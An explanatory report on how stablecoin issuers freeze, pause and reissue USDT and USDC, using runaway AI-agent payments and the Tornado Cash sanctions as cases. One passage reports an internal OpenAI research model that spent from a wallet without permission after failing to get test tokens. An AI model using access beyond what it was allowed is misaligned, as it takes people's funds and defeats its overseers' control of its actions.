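# Stablecoin issuer freezes as a way to stop on-chain payments

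## Stablecoins, their issuers, and the question of a brake

A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually one US dollar. Two companies, Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC), issue most of the stablecoins in circulation. An issuer creates the token, holds the reserves behind it and controls the program that records who owns how much. That program also lets the issuer freeze an address, which means blacklisting it so that the issuer's token can no longer move there.

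*Can Stablecoins Be Frozen?* (2026), a guide from the trade blog Stablecoin Insider, attributes almost all freezes so far to law enforcement or sanctions. But AI programs have begun to pay for things on blockchains without a person approving each payment. These payments were still small in total, at about $73 million by May 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents. If payments like these went wrong on a large scale, an issuer's freeze would be one of the few existing ways to stop money that is already on a blockchain. Whether a freeze would work depends heavily on the mechanics, so it helps to follow one payment.

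### One transfer of 10 USDC

Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob 10 USDC on Ethereum, one of the blockchains that carry the token. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions. Thousands of independent operators each keep a copy and update it by the same rules, so no bank or company has to maintain the ledger.

Alice appears on this ledger as an address, a string of 42 characters that works as an account number. Her software calculates a public key from a private key, which is a random secret number, and then calculates the address from the public key. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, explains that nobody can work out the private key from the public key. Anyone who knows the private key can spend from the address. Creating an address is free and requires no identity check, so a single person or program can have thousands.

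The USDC itself sits in a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. A contract has an address like Alice's but no private key, so its code alone determines what happens to the tokens in it. *ERC-20 Token Standard* describes the template that most Ethereum tokens follow. A token contract of this kind is essentially a table of addresses and their balances.

So Alice does not send Bob anything directly. The payment goes like this:

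1. Her wallet software writes a message to the USDC contract. It calls a function named "transfer" and gives Bob's address and the amount, 10.
2. She signs the message with her private key. Anyone can check the signature and see that it came from the holder of that key, without learning the key.
3. She attaches a fee in ether, Ethereum's own coin, and the message goes out to the network.
4. The network's computers run the contract's code. If Alice's row shows at least 10, the code subtracts 10 there and adds 10 to Bob's row.
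5. The new balances become part of the next block of the ledger.

*Ethereum accounts* points out that people who own crypto assets hold only keys, while the funds stay on the ledger. Alice's USDC is a number in a table inside a program that Circle wrote, and Circle could write any condition it liked into step 4. One condition it wrote is that neither address may be on its blacklist. If the conditions hold, the payment goes through for good. Circle warns in its *Legal & Privacy* terms, which it applies to every USDC holder, that transactions are not reversible, even when the sender has mistyped the address.

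### Why the issuer never lets go of the contract

Circle creates new USDC when a customer wires it dollars. A trading firm, for example, opens an account at Circle Mint, the company's service for creating and redeeming tokens, and wires $1 million from its bank. Circle credits the firm with 1 million USDC, which the firm can then send to addresses on a blockchain. To redeem tokens, the firm requests a payout, and Circle debits the tokens and wires back the dollars. According to Circle's *How minting works*, a domestic wire that arrives before the daily cutoff settles the same day, an international wire takes one to three business days, and a redemption typically pays out on the next business day.

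Circle commits to keeping one dollar, or dollar assets of equal value, for every USDC in circulation, in accounts separate from its own money. Only Circle Mint account holders can redeem USDC for that dollar. Under Circle's terms, other USDC owners are not its customers. If Bob has no account, he cannot redeem his 10 USDC and has to spend or sell them. He can usually sell them for very close to $10, because account holders can buy any USDC that trades below a dollar and redeem it for a dollar, but Circle does not guarantee the price on other companies' platforms.

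An issuer of redeemable dollar tokens can't really give up every special right over its contract, as a programmer publishing another kind of token can. Circle has to create tokens whenever dollars come in and destroy them whenever dollars go out, so somebody must keep privileged access for as long as the token exists. Circle's privileges also go beyond creating and destroying tokens. Its technical documentation lists separate roles for creating tokens, blacklisting addresses, pausing the whole contract and replacing its code, and Circle controls the address behind every role. Several of the reasons it gives are defensive. An upgrade can fix a bug, a pause can contain a serious bug or a stolen key, and a limit on how many tokens each minting address may create reduces the damage if an intruder takes one over.

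Regulators also have a legal route to act on USDC through its issuer, Circle. Circle keeps the reserves at US-regulated financial institutions, and its terms allow it to freeze tokens, and even surrender the dollars behind them, when a government authority serves it with a valid order.

So tokens never leave Circle's program, however many times they change hands. Circle doesn't approve Alice's payment or need to know that it happened, but the payment runs on code that Circle can change.

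The issuer controls only the token contract, though. Circle says it cannot fix problems in the underlying blockchains. It also has to manage a separate contract on each blockchain where the token runs, and Circle's *USDC contract addresses* is a long list of them.

Unlike a stablecoin, ether has no issuer. It is a native coin, meaning a blockchain's own coin, like bitcoin on the Bitcoin network. *Technical intro to ether* explains that the protocol creates new ether to reward the operators who add blocks to the ledger. Ether has no reserves or redemption desk, and users cannot create more of it. Alice's ether balance is a field in her own account, whereas her USDC balance is an entry in the issuer's contract. If she pays Bob in ether, the transfer doesn't run through any company's code, so no company can block it by putting her on a list. A thief with a million dollars in USDC therefore has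 a reason to swap it for ether before the issuer can freeze it.

### How much there is, and where it sits

Stablecoin supply shrank in late 2026, so the date of any figure matters. On November 12, dollar stablecoins totaled $289.07 billion, including $175.65 billion of Tether's USDT and $69.89 billion of Circle's USDC, according to EconoTimes's *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days* (2026). That gives Tether about 61% of the market and Circle about 24%. By December 1 the total was $279.26 billion, down 5.4% over 30 days, according to Whale Alert's *Stablecoin supply falls 5.4% to $279.26B* (2026).

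The two companies' combined share of the market has held up better than the market's total value. Dune's *A Behavioral Map of Stablecoins* put their share at 83% at the end of June, when the market stood at about $312 billion. In November it was 85%. *Mapping Stablecoin Supply* (Ahmed and Bhattacharya, 2026) counts only stablecoins with conventional reserves, and USDT and USDC make up 95% of that group. Much of the rest of the market consists of tokens with other designs, some of which have no company that could freeze them.

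Holders keep these tokens in several kinds of places, and the differences matter for anyone hoping to stop a payment.

An exchange is a company where customers trade crypto assets, and it generally holds their tokens at its own addresses. To pay out withdrawals around the clock, it keeps some of them in hot wallets, which are addresses whose private keys are stored on internet-connected machines. Ahmed and Bhattacharya found $76 billion of stablecoins at exchanges, nearly 30% of the supply they studied. Exchanges identify their customers, so someone can usually link this money to a name.

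A decentralized finance (DeFi) protocol is a program on a blockchain that trades, lends or pools tokens without a company handling each transaction. It mixes many users' tokens at shared addresses.

A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, usually by locking tokens in a contract on the first and creating substitutes on the second. Circle says in its *Legal & Privacy* terms for bridged USDC that it does not issue or redeem the substitutes and holds no dollars against them. They are backed only by the USDC locked in the contract.

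That leaves about half of the stablecoins in Ahmed and Bhattacharya's data at addresses the researchers could not connect with any venue. An issuer can freeze an address without knowing who owns it, but it needs a reason to pick that address out of millions. Exchanges hold about 70% of the USDT on Ethereum but under 5% on Tron, a rival blockchain that carries roughly as much USDT.

### The circuit breaker as a model

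After the 1987 crash, US stock markets adopted an emergency brake in the form of circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall too far too fast. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor page from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that the current rules depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen from its previous close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
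|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

Single stocks have their own version, which pauses trading in a stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds.

Three things make this work. The halt has a time limit, so a false alarm does little harm. Everybody knows the thresholds in advance, so no official has to decide on the spot whether things are bad enough. And there is a place to apply the halt. American shares trade on more than one exchange, but the exchanges are few, known and regulated, and they have agreed to stop together.

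Ethereum has no such place. It has no closing time and no operator with authority over the others, and its designers regard that as the point of it. Programs that run on Ethereum could include their own circuit breakers, but *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026), a proposal for a bridge that slows down under stress, describes these as rare in DeFi. It names one exception, the emergency shutdown of the lending protocol MakerDAO, which can only stop the whole system.

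A second gap, which gets less attention, is the lack of an agreed measure for identifying payments that should not be happening. Regulators can base a rule on a fall in market prices because the fall is a number everyone can see. But ten thousand small transfers in an hour could be a malfunction or a busy day at a shop.

A stablecoin has an operator, even though the network it runs on does not. Circle can't halt Ethereum, but it can halt USDC on Ethereum, either for everybody with a global pause or for one address with a freeze. Neither currently looks much like a stock market circuit breaker, which briefly stops trading for everyone under a published rule. Circle describes the pause as a response to serious bugs and stolen keys. It also reserves the right to block individual addresses that it determines "in its sole discretion" may be associated with illegal activity or a breach of its terms.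 That clause sets no threshold and no time limit, so a freeze can last as long as Circle chooses.

### Runaway payments

Runaway payments are automated payments that continue or multiply against the wishes of the money's owner or in a way that harms others. In an invented example, a company gives an AI agent an address with 5,000 USDC and has it buy exchange-rate quotes at 0.05 USDC each. The seller then changes the format of its replies. The agent can't read the new format, so it treats each reply as a failed request and tries again, ten times a second. It now spends 1,800 USDC an hour, which will empty the address in under three hours. Each payment has a valid signature and can't be reversed.

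Loops like this do occur. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial company met a corrupted record and, without any attack, repeatedly tried to repair it, making more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. These were charges on a cloud account, which a customer can at least dispute, but on a blockchain the money would have been gone. Edge & Node, which sells wallets with spending limits and so has a commercial interest in this concern, says that an agent that pays per request and gets stuck in a loop will keep paying until its funds run out.

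Unwanted payments can also happen without any loop. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was supposed to update a crypto trading app. When it failed to get free tokens for a test, it found a wallet that had some and spent from it without permission. The harm was slight because the tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. Still, the network could not distinguish these payments from authorised ones.

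In the invented case, the company can switch off its own agent, which is a better remedy than any issuer could offer. Stopping the payments is harder when the owner doesn't notice, can't regain control or doesn't want to, and many agents are paying one another across thousands of addresses. Tether and Circle could then stop the payments only if the agents were using tokens that an issuer can freeze, and if someone could tell the issuer which addresses to freeze before the money moved elsewhere. The agents would also have to lack an easy way to continue in ether or another coin that has no issuer. And the issuers would have to be willing to freeze addresses knowing that some belonged to people who had done nothing wrong.

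## What a freeze does in the token's code

An issuer can interfere with tokens that other people hold in four ways:

- It can freeze an address, which stops the issuer's token from leaving that address. The tokens stay where they are.
- It can declare a global pause, which stops every transfer of the token on one blockchain.
- It can destroy the tokens at a frozen address and issue the same number to somebody else.
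- It can refuse redemption, which means that it won't pay out dollars for a holder's tokens.

Tether and Circle can both freeze individual addresses and pause all transfers. With the code now running on Ethereum, only Tether can destroy tokens at someone else's address. Refusing redemption barely involves the code, since the company refuses by not sending a bank transfer.

### Tether's blacklist

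Anyone can read the source code of the USDT contract on Ethereum, which Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, reproduces in full. The freeze takes up very few lines of it. Besides its table of balances, the contract keeps a table called "isBlackListed", in which every address starts with the value false. The function "addBlackList" changes an address's value to true, and "removeBlackList" changes it back. Only Tether, the contract's owner, can call them. Neither function has a field for an amount, a reason or an end date, so Tether can't freeze half a balance or set a freeze to expire. Each call covers a single address, so freezing someone who has a thousand addresses takes a thousand calls.

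The table blocks payments only because the two functions that move tokens each contain a line that looks up an address in it. The "transfer" function makes an ordinary payment, while "transferFrom" works like a direct debit. A holder first gives another address permission to take up to a certain amount, called an allowance, and that address can then collect the money at any time. OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited Tether's code, criticized the reliance on hand-written checks as poor design. If a programmer added a third function for moving tokens and forgot the check, that function would bypass every freeze.

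Both lines check only the address whose tokens are about to move, so a frozen address can still receive USDT that it can't spend. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), an investigation by a blockchain data company, found that people had paid $918 million into addresses that Tether had already frozen on Ethereum and Tron. Nearly three in ten frozen addresses received something after the freeze. The payers had no warning, because their wallets showed an ordinary confirmed payment.

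Whether a freeze stops automated payments therefore depends on whether Tether freezes the sender's address or the recipient's. Take the invented agent that keeps buying exchange-rate quotes it can't read, and suppose it pays in USDT. If Tether froze the seller's address, the agent would keep paying, and the money would pile up there without anyone being able to use it. Tether would have to freeze the agent's address to stop the loss.

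Freezes also leave a gap in direct debits, because the check in "transferFrom" looks up the address the money comes from but not the address collecting it. If Tether freezes a shop that holds allowances from its customers, those allowances remain valid.

### One rejected transfer

On November 9, 2026, Tether froze five Ethereum addresses that together held about 24.35 million USDT, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). Tether froze all five in the same block, at 19:25 UTC. The largest address held about 13.25 million USDT. Suppose its owner had tried to send 1,000 USDT to an exchange a few minutes later.

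1. The owner's wallet writes a message that calls "transfer" with the exchange's address and the amount, and the owner signs it. Tether has no control over the private key, so the signature is valid.
2. The owner attaches a fee in ether. The freeze applies only to USDT, so the address can still pay the fee.
3. An Ethereum operator puts the transaction into a block. Ethereum itself has no rule about Tether's blacklist.
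4. The network's computers run the USDT contract's code, which first checks whether Tether has paused the whole token. It hasn't.
5. The code looks up the sender in "isBlackListed" and finds the value true. It requires false, so it stops there, before reaching the lines that change balances.
6. The ledger records a failed transaction. The address still holds 13.25 million USDT, and the owner has lost the fee.

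A freeze covers one token at one address on one blockchain. The owner can still send ether or another company's tokens from that address.

### Circle's checks on both ends

Circle's contract divides its powers among separate roles, and the address with the "blacklister" role can freeze other addresses. According to Circle's technical documentation, a blacklisted address can't send or receive USDC or call either of the transfer functions. In the current version of the code, a frozen holder can still grant an allowance, but Circle considers this meaningless because nobody can spend the allowance.

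USDC also lets a payer sign an authorization for a payment and have somebody else submit it to the network and cover the fee. Circle's *FiatTokenV2 2*, the current version of the contract, checks whether the payer or the payee is frozen, but not whether the submitter is. This gap is smaller than it may sound, because the submitter never owns the money.

| Function | Tests payer | Tests payee | Tests the address that makes the call |
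|---|---|---|---|
| USDT "transfer" | Yes | No | Same address as the payer |
| USDT "transferFrom" | Yes | No | No |
| USDC "transfer" | Yes | Yes | Same address as the payer |
| USDC "transferFrom" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| USDC payment by signed authorization | Yes | Yes | No |

If the looping agent paid in USDC, Circle could stop it by freezing either the agent's address or the seller's. Freezing the seller's address would also stop everyone else's payments to it, and the payers would keep their money. So when many programs pay the same few recipients, Circle can stop the payments by freezing a handful of addresses, while stopping them in USDT might take thousands of freezes.

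Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum, documents a token standard that checks the sender, receiver and caller separately and rejects a transfer if any of them is barred. The issuer can set a policy for each.

### Pausing everyone

Tether's contract has a second switch, a single value called "paused". While it is on, every transfer of USDT on that blockchain fails, whoever sends it. Circle's "pauser" role can pause USDC in the same way, which also stops the creation and destruction of tokens. Both pauses last until the issuer lifts them.

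Both issuers can keep editing the blacklist during a pause. Tether's freezing functions work whether or not the token is paused, and Circle says it deliberately left its blacklist functions running because it might need them to fix whatever caused the pause. So an issuer could in principle pause the token to stop anyone from moving tokens out of reach, take as long as it needed to work out which addresses to freeze, freeze them, and then lift the pause. But the pause would also stop transfers for every shop, exchange and lender that uses the token on that blockchain, which may be why Circle reserves it for serious bugs and stolen keys.

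There is little evidence on whether either company has ever paused its token. Both contracts write a public entry to the ledger when a pause begins, so pauses can be counted. *Decoding TRON* (2025), a study of the Tron blockchain's data, counted the entries made by the USDT contract there and lists about 1.75 billion transfers, 805 freezes, 51 releases and 303 destroyed balances, but no pauses. The list may leave out rare kinds of entry, and it seems to stop early, since Bitquery counted 8,017 freezes on Tron by August 2026. It also doesn't cover USDC, or USDT on Ethereum. There has probably been no long pause of either token on a major blockchain, because it would have interrupted so much business that it would be hard to miss. But this inference rests on a lack of reports, and a brief pause on a minor blockchain could easily have gone unnoticed.

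### Destroying tokens and issuing new ones

A freeze leaves the tokens with their holder, so it does not by itself return stolen money to a victim. Tether can also call "destroyBlackFunds", which works only on blacklisted addresses. It sets the address's balance to zero and subtracts the same amount from the total supply. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, points out that this is the only one of the three blacklist functions that changes a balance.

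The function always wipes out the address's whole balance, including anything people have sent there since the freeze. It can't separate stolen money from legitimate money.

The contract has no single function to "burn and reissue" tokens. After destroying a balance, Tether creates new tokens at its own address with the function "issue" and sends them to the victim or the police in an ordinary transfer. The code does not require Tether to replace the destroyed tokens. *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a report by AMLBot, a company that sells compliance software, describes a 2024 fraud case in which the FBI traced stolen bitcoin to addresses on Tron. Tether froze the addresses at the FBI's request and later created new USDT to repay the victim.

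The dollars backing the tokens stay in Tether's reserves throughout. Destroying a token only cancels a claim on those reserves, as Bitquery explains. If Tether reissues the tokens, the same dollars back the new ones. Otherwise, Tether keeps the dollars with one fewer claim against them. The ledger doesn't show whether Tether replaced the destroyed tokens in a given case. On June 18, 2025, Tether destroyed just under $196 million of USDT at eight addresses within 24 seconds, and issued a billion new USDT the same day. Bitquery treats the new issue as routine treasury business, not a replacement.

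Circle's contract has no equivalent function. The addresses that Circle authorizes to destroy USDC can destroy only tokens they hold, and AMLBot confirms that Circle offers no burn and reissue. But Circle can replace the contract's code and could add such a function. Its terms also allow it, without a code change, to hand over the dollars behind frozen tokens under a valid order.

### Refusing redemption

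Only Tether can call the "redeem" function in its token contract, and the function destroys only tokens at Tether's own address. To redeem tokens, a customer sends them to Tether, which destroys them and then wires dollars to the customer. A freeze prevents the customer from sending the tokens. Tether can also block a redemption without a freeze by refusing to wire the dollars.

A freeze therefore includes a refusal of redemption. *StableAML* (2026), a research paper on detecting money laundering in stablecoins, defines a freeze as preventing an address from transferring, redeeming or otherwise moving its tokens. An issuer can also refuse redemption without freezing the address. If Circle closes a trading firm's account but leaves its address alone, the firm can sell its USDC on an exchange to someone who can still redeem it with Circle.

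Refusing to redeem a holder's tokens does very little to stop payments, because two programs can pay each other in USDC all day without redeeming any. Refusing everyone would do more, because traders' ability to redeem holds the price near a dollar, but the issuer would in effect be attacking its own token.

### Who holds the keys

Every privileged function in Tether's contract requires the call to come from the owner's address, so whoever controls that address can freeze, pause, destroy and issue. Bitquery describes the freeze and the deletion as the work of a single key. That is accurate for the token contract, which requires no second approval, but the owner's address is itself a multisig, a contract that acts only after several people have signed.

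Circle's separate roles limit the damage from a stolen key. A thief with the blacklister's key could freeze people's addresses but couldn't create USDC. Circle could then use the owner role to make a new address the blacklister. According to AMLBot, Circle's compliance team holds the keys for these functions.

Tether's multisig protects holders too, because no single employee can freeze an address alone. But it has an awkward side effect. A freeze takes three steps:

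1. One signer sends the multisig a proposal, which contains the command "addBlackList" and the address to be frozen.
2. One or more other signers check the proposal and confirm it.
3. Once there are enough confirmations, the multisig calls the USDT contract, and the freeze takes effect.

The proposal appears on a public ledger, so anyone can immediately see which address Tether is about to freeze. The holder can still move the tokens there until the last step.

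AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* (2025) found that more than $78 million in USDT had left addresses on Ethereum and Tron during this interval since 2017, and it describes one interval of 44 minutes. The delay on Ethereum can be much longer. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counted 116 sizable bursts of outgoing USDT during the interval on Ethereum alone, worth $73.7 million, with a median delay of 5.3 hours. Other accounts have misreported AMLBot's result. *Stablecoin Blacklisting*, a guide from the payments company Spark, gives 44 minutes as the average and wrongly says that Ethereum has no comparable delay, while BlockSec describes 44 minutes as the upper end on Tron.

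Neither count proves that the holders were watching for a proposal, since some of them would have moved their money that day anyway. The $78 million is also only about 3% of the more than $2.7 billion that Tether told AMLBot it had frozen or reissued. Tether didn't dispute the delay, but described it as a drawback of a system in which nobody can freeze an address alone.

That defense justifies requiring several signatures, but not collecting them in public one at a time. Signers can exchange signatures privately and publish them together in one transaction, which keeps the protection and closes the gap. Collecting signatures also doesn't have to take hours. After the October 2026 theft from the exchange Binance, Tether and Circle froze about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

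USDC has no such interval, because the blacklister freezes an address in a single transaction. That transaction still has to wait for a place in a block, and a payment that gets in ahead of it goes through. A freeze can also fail. Wu and colleagues found eight USDT freezes between October 2021 and February 2024 that failed because the transaction didn't allow for enough computation.

### Tron, Solana and the XRP Ledger

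Most USDT freezes now happen on Tron, where Tether's contract has the same functions for freezing addresses and destroying their tokens. Frozen addresses can still receive tokens there too, and Tether again uses a multisig, so pending freezes are visible.

On Solana, an issuer normally uses a standard program that many tokens share instead of writing its own, and names a "freeze authority" when it creates the token. The freeze applies to a token account, which holds one kind of token for one owner. Like a frozen USDC address on Ethereum, a frozen token account can neither send nor receive, but its owner can open another one. The original version of the program, which USDC and USDT use, doesn't let the issuer pause a whole token or destroy tokens in someone else's account.

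On the XRP Ledger, the freeze is part of the blockchain's own rules. An ordinary freeze stops a holder from sending the token to anyone except the issuer, and a global freeze does the same to all holders. A frozen holder can therefore still return tokens for redemption if the issuer is willing to pay. On Ethereum, a freeze blocks these returns too. Issuers on the XRP Ledger can permanently give up the power to freeze individual holders.

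### Pools, receipts and copies

All of these definitions assume that the tokens at an address belong to whoever controls it, which isn't true in much of DeFi. The simplest exception is a shared pool, which appears in Circle's table as one address with one balance. The pool's own contract records how much each person put in, but Circle's code never reads that record, so Circle can freeze only the whole pool or none of it.

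A court order put Circle in this position in May 2026. Zama, a privacy software company, runs a contract that takes USDC deposits and issues the same amount of cUSDC, a token with encrypted balances. One depositor, whose money was the subject of a lawsuit, had put in about $12.4 million, more than 99% of the pool. The Defiant's *Circle Freeze on Zama's Confidential USDC Locks $12.6M of User Funds* reports that the order named the pool, not the depositor, and that Circle froze all of it, including the money of depositors unconnected to the case. The court lifted the freeze three days later. Freezing the depositor's own address would have spared the others, but it wouldn't have frozen the disputed money, which had left that address on May 11.

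A frozen pool of USDT would be worse in that it would keep taking deposits it couldn't pay out, unless its operators closed it. This is because Tether's code doesn't check whether the payee is frozen.

Someone who lends USDC through a lending protocol typically gets a receipt token, which entitles its holder to the deposit plus interest and which the holder can sell or give away. If Circle freezes the lender's address, the deposited USDC has already left that address for the protocol. The receipt token has its own contract, so it can still move unless its programmers made it check Circle's blacklist. The lender can't withdraw the USDC to the frozen address, because Circle's code would reject the payee. With USDT, the withdrawal would succeed, but the money would then be stuck at that address. Spark warns that lenders could lose money if an issuer freezes a borrower's collateral, but where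 the protocol holds the collateral in a pool, the issuer would have to freeze the protocol's own address.

Programmers can choose to make one token follow another token's freezes. After its dispute, Zama (2026) announced that when Circle freezes an address, cUSDC held there will freeze automatically. Circle doesn't control cUSDC, so its freezes will extend to that token only because Zama chose to apply them.

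Circle has even less control over the copies of USDC that bridges create, because someone else owns their contracts. Circle publishes a recommended design for USDC-backed tokens that other blockchains issue, in which the contract's owner typically controls the administrative functions. The design is optional, so a copy may or may not have a freeze function. If it has none, all Circle can do is freeze the real USDC that the bridge has locked up. That would leave every holder of the copy with a token whose backing was inaccessible, but payments in the copy would continue for as long as people were willing to accept it.

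The bridge's operators may also be able to stop transfers themselves. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), a study of emergency powers on blockchains, reports that after an attack on the trading protocol Balancer in November 2025, the board that governs the Gnosis bridge temporarily halted outflows of several major tokens, including USDC. The halt didn't require Circle to freeze any USDC.

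## Tornado Cash: sanctions against a program with no operator

Unlike Zama's pool and the Gnosis bridge, Tornado Cash had no one in charge whom a court or a worried user could contact. It is a mixer, a program on Ethereum that hides where money came from, and its developers had given up control of its core two years before the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. It held a lot of ether, which no company can freeze, and a little USDC, which Circle can freeze, so the effect of an issuer's freeze can be compared with the effect of sanctions alone within one program.

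### How the mixer breaks the link

If Alice moves 1 ether from one of her addresses to another, anyone reading the ledger can see the connection. Tornado Cash puts a shared pool between the two addresses. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe how it works:

1. Alice's software picks a random secret and calculates a fingerprint of it, a number from which nobody can work back to the secret.
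2. She sends exactly 1 ether to the pool, along with the fingerprint. The pool's contract adds the fingerprint to its list of deposits.
3. Some time later, her software produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that she knows the secret behind one of the fingerprints on the list, without revealing which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to a new address of her choice. It also records a code derived from the secret, so that she can't withdraw twice.

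Each pool accepts deposits of only one size, either 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, because an observer could easily match a deposit of 3.7 ether to a withdrawal of 3.7 ether. Privacy depends on the number of depositors. If a thousand addresses have each put 1 ether into the pool, a withdrawal could belong to any of them, but if Alice is the only depositor, it must be hers.

Alice's new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it some would reveal the link she is trying to hide. So she can use a relayer, who submits the withdrawal, pays the fee and keeps a small cut. In an example from Cristodaro and colleagues, the relayer takes 0.02 ether and Alice receives 0.98. The relayer can't redirect the money because the proof fixes where it goes.

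Tornado Cash also had pools for tokens such as USDC and USDT. These pools worked the same way, except that each pool's balance was a row in an issuer's table.

### Nobody left to switch it off

A group of developers that included Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev put the first pools on Ethereum in 2019 and could still change the code at that point. They gave up this power in 2020, in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the appeals court opinion that later undid the sanctions. Since then, nobody has been able to change or remove at least twenty contracts, including the pools, or stop anyone from using them.

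Unlike a stablecoin, a mixer has no reserves to manage, so once its code works, it doesn't need an owner.

Some parts of Tornado Cash could still be changed. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on features such as the register of relayers, but not on the pools. The mixer also had a website that made it easy to use, though people with enough skill could call the contracts directly.

### What the Treasury put on its list

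The U.S. Treasury (2022) sanctioned Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022, under Executive Order 13694, which allows sanctions against anyone who materially supports serious cyberattacks from abroad. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group.

The $7 billion is probably closer to the total that had ever passed through Tornado Cash, including legitimate deposits, than to the amount laundered. The three thefts that the Treasury named add up to about $559 million, and according to Willett's opinion, nearly a quarter of the money entering mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering.

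The August list covered the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. The Treasury had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, three months earlier, but Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022) describes the Tornado Cash designation as the Treasury's first of a software protocol that was not an entity. This made the designation legally vulnerable, since sanctions law is about people and organizations. In November 2022 the Treasury replaced it with one that listed 53 Ethereum addresses and treated Tornado Cash as an organization made up of its TORN holders.

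A designation blocks any of the target's property that a US person controls and forbids US persons to deal with the target. It doesn't stop code from running, so the pools went on accepting deposits and paying withdrawals, and the Treasury had to rely on people and companies to stay away from them.

### Circle froze within hours and Tether waited

Circle was one of those companies. Cointelegraph (2022) reported its freeze by 4:59 p.m. Eastern time on the day of the announcement. Centre, the consortium through which Circle and the exchange Coinbase then ran USDC, froze 38 addresses that day, according to The Defiant. The next day, Circle said it had also blocked transfers between its customers' accounts and the sanctioned addresses.

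The frozen sums were small. The Block's *Circle freezes USDC funds in Tornado Cash's US Treasury-sanctioned wallets* reported at least 75,000 USDC. ForkLog's *Circle freezes USDC on Tornado Cash addresses amid U.S. sanctions* reported a developer's complaint that the money belonged to unsuspecting users. Another 149 USDC had been donated to the project.

For the USDC pool, though, the freeze blocked both deposits and withdrawals, because Circle's code checks the sender and the recipient of every transfer. Circle did not have to change Tornado Cash's code to do this. Depositors still had their secrets, and the pool's contract would still have accepted their proofs, but it could not send them the USDC.

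Circle had some reservations about this. In *OFAC's Designation of Tornado Cash* (2022), published four days later, it said the sanctions had increased the tension between open software, privacy and the fight against financial crime, and it promised to lobby for privacy.

Tether did nothing to the addresses. Fortune (2022), which had confirmed Circle's freeze from ledger data, reported on August 24 that Tether called such a step reckless. In a public statement that August, Tether gave several reasons:

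- It applied sanctions to its own customers, whose identities it had checked, but the Treasury had never said that an issuer must also freeze addresses on the secondary market, meaning those of people who got their USDT from somebody else.
- No US agency had asked for a freeze, although Tether was in contact with law enforcement almost daily.
- A freeze without instructions could alert suspects and spoil an investigation.
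- Tether was not a US person and did not operate in the United States.

Tether added that the issuer Paxos had not frozen the addresses either, and it called Circle's move premature.

Freezing an address can tip off suspects, and Tether said police sometimes told it to leave an address alone for that reason. That concern is much weaker here because the Treasury had just published the addresses, so any suspects had already been warned. The two companies differed mainly in their legal positions. Circle was an American company facing a prohibition that named specific addresses, while Tether could plausibly argue that nobody had ordered it to act.

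In December 2023, Tether changed course and announced that it would voluntarily freeze secondary-market addresses on the Treasury's sanctions list, both new entries and existing ones. The list then included Tornado Cash. Tether thus acted sixteen months after the Tornado Cash sanctions, while the other issuer had acted within hours, even though both issuers' code had allowed freezes from the start. The GENIUS Act, a US stablecoin law passed in 2025, has since changed what issuers have to do.

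### What happened to the ether

Cristodaro and colleagues counted more than 200,000 ether in Tornado Cash's ether pools before the sanctions, worth well over $300 million at the time. The frozen USDC was worth less than a thousandth of that. No issuer could freeze the ether, so its movements show what sanctions achieved without a freeze.

The most careful study is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024). It covers every deposit and withdrawal in the four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compares weekly averages before and after the designation.

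| Weekly average, ether pools | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Deposits and withdrawals together fell by about 72%. The fall was too abrupt for the general slump in crypto markets in 2022 to explain much of it. The slump could still account for some of the fall, because the comparison has no control group, such as a similar mixer that the Treasury did not sanction. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) puts the drop in daily deposits at about 83% over the first weeks.

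Cristodaro and colleagues report a steeper fall, of more than 90% within a month, but some of their figures are inconsistent. They give an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions, which would total about half a million over those two and a half years. Their table lists only about 202,000 for the whole period up to June 2025. The 3,800 looks more like a peak than an average, and the New York Fed's numbers are safer to rely on.

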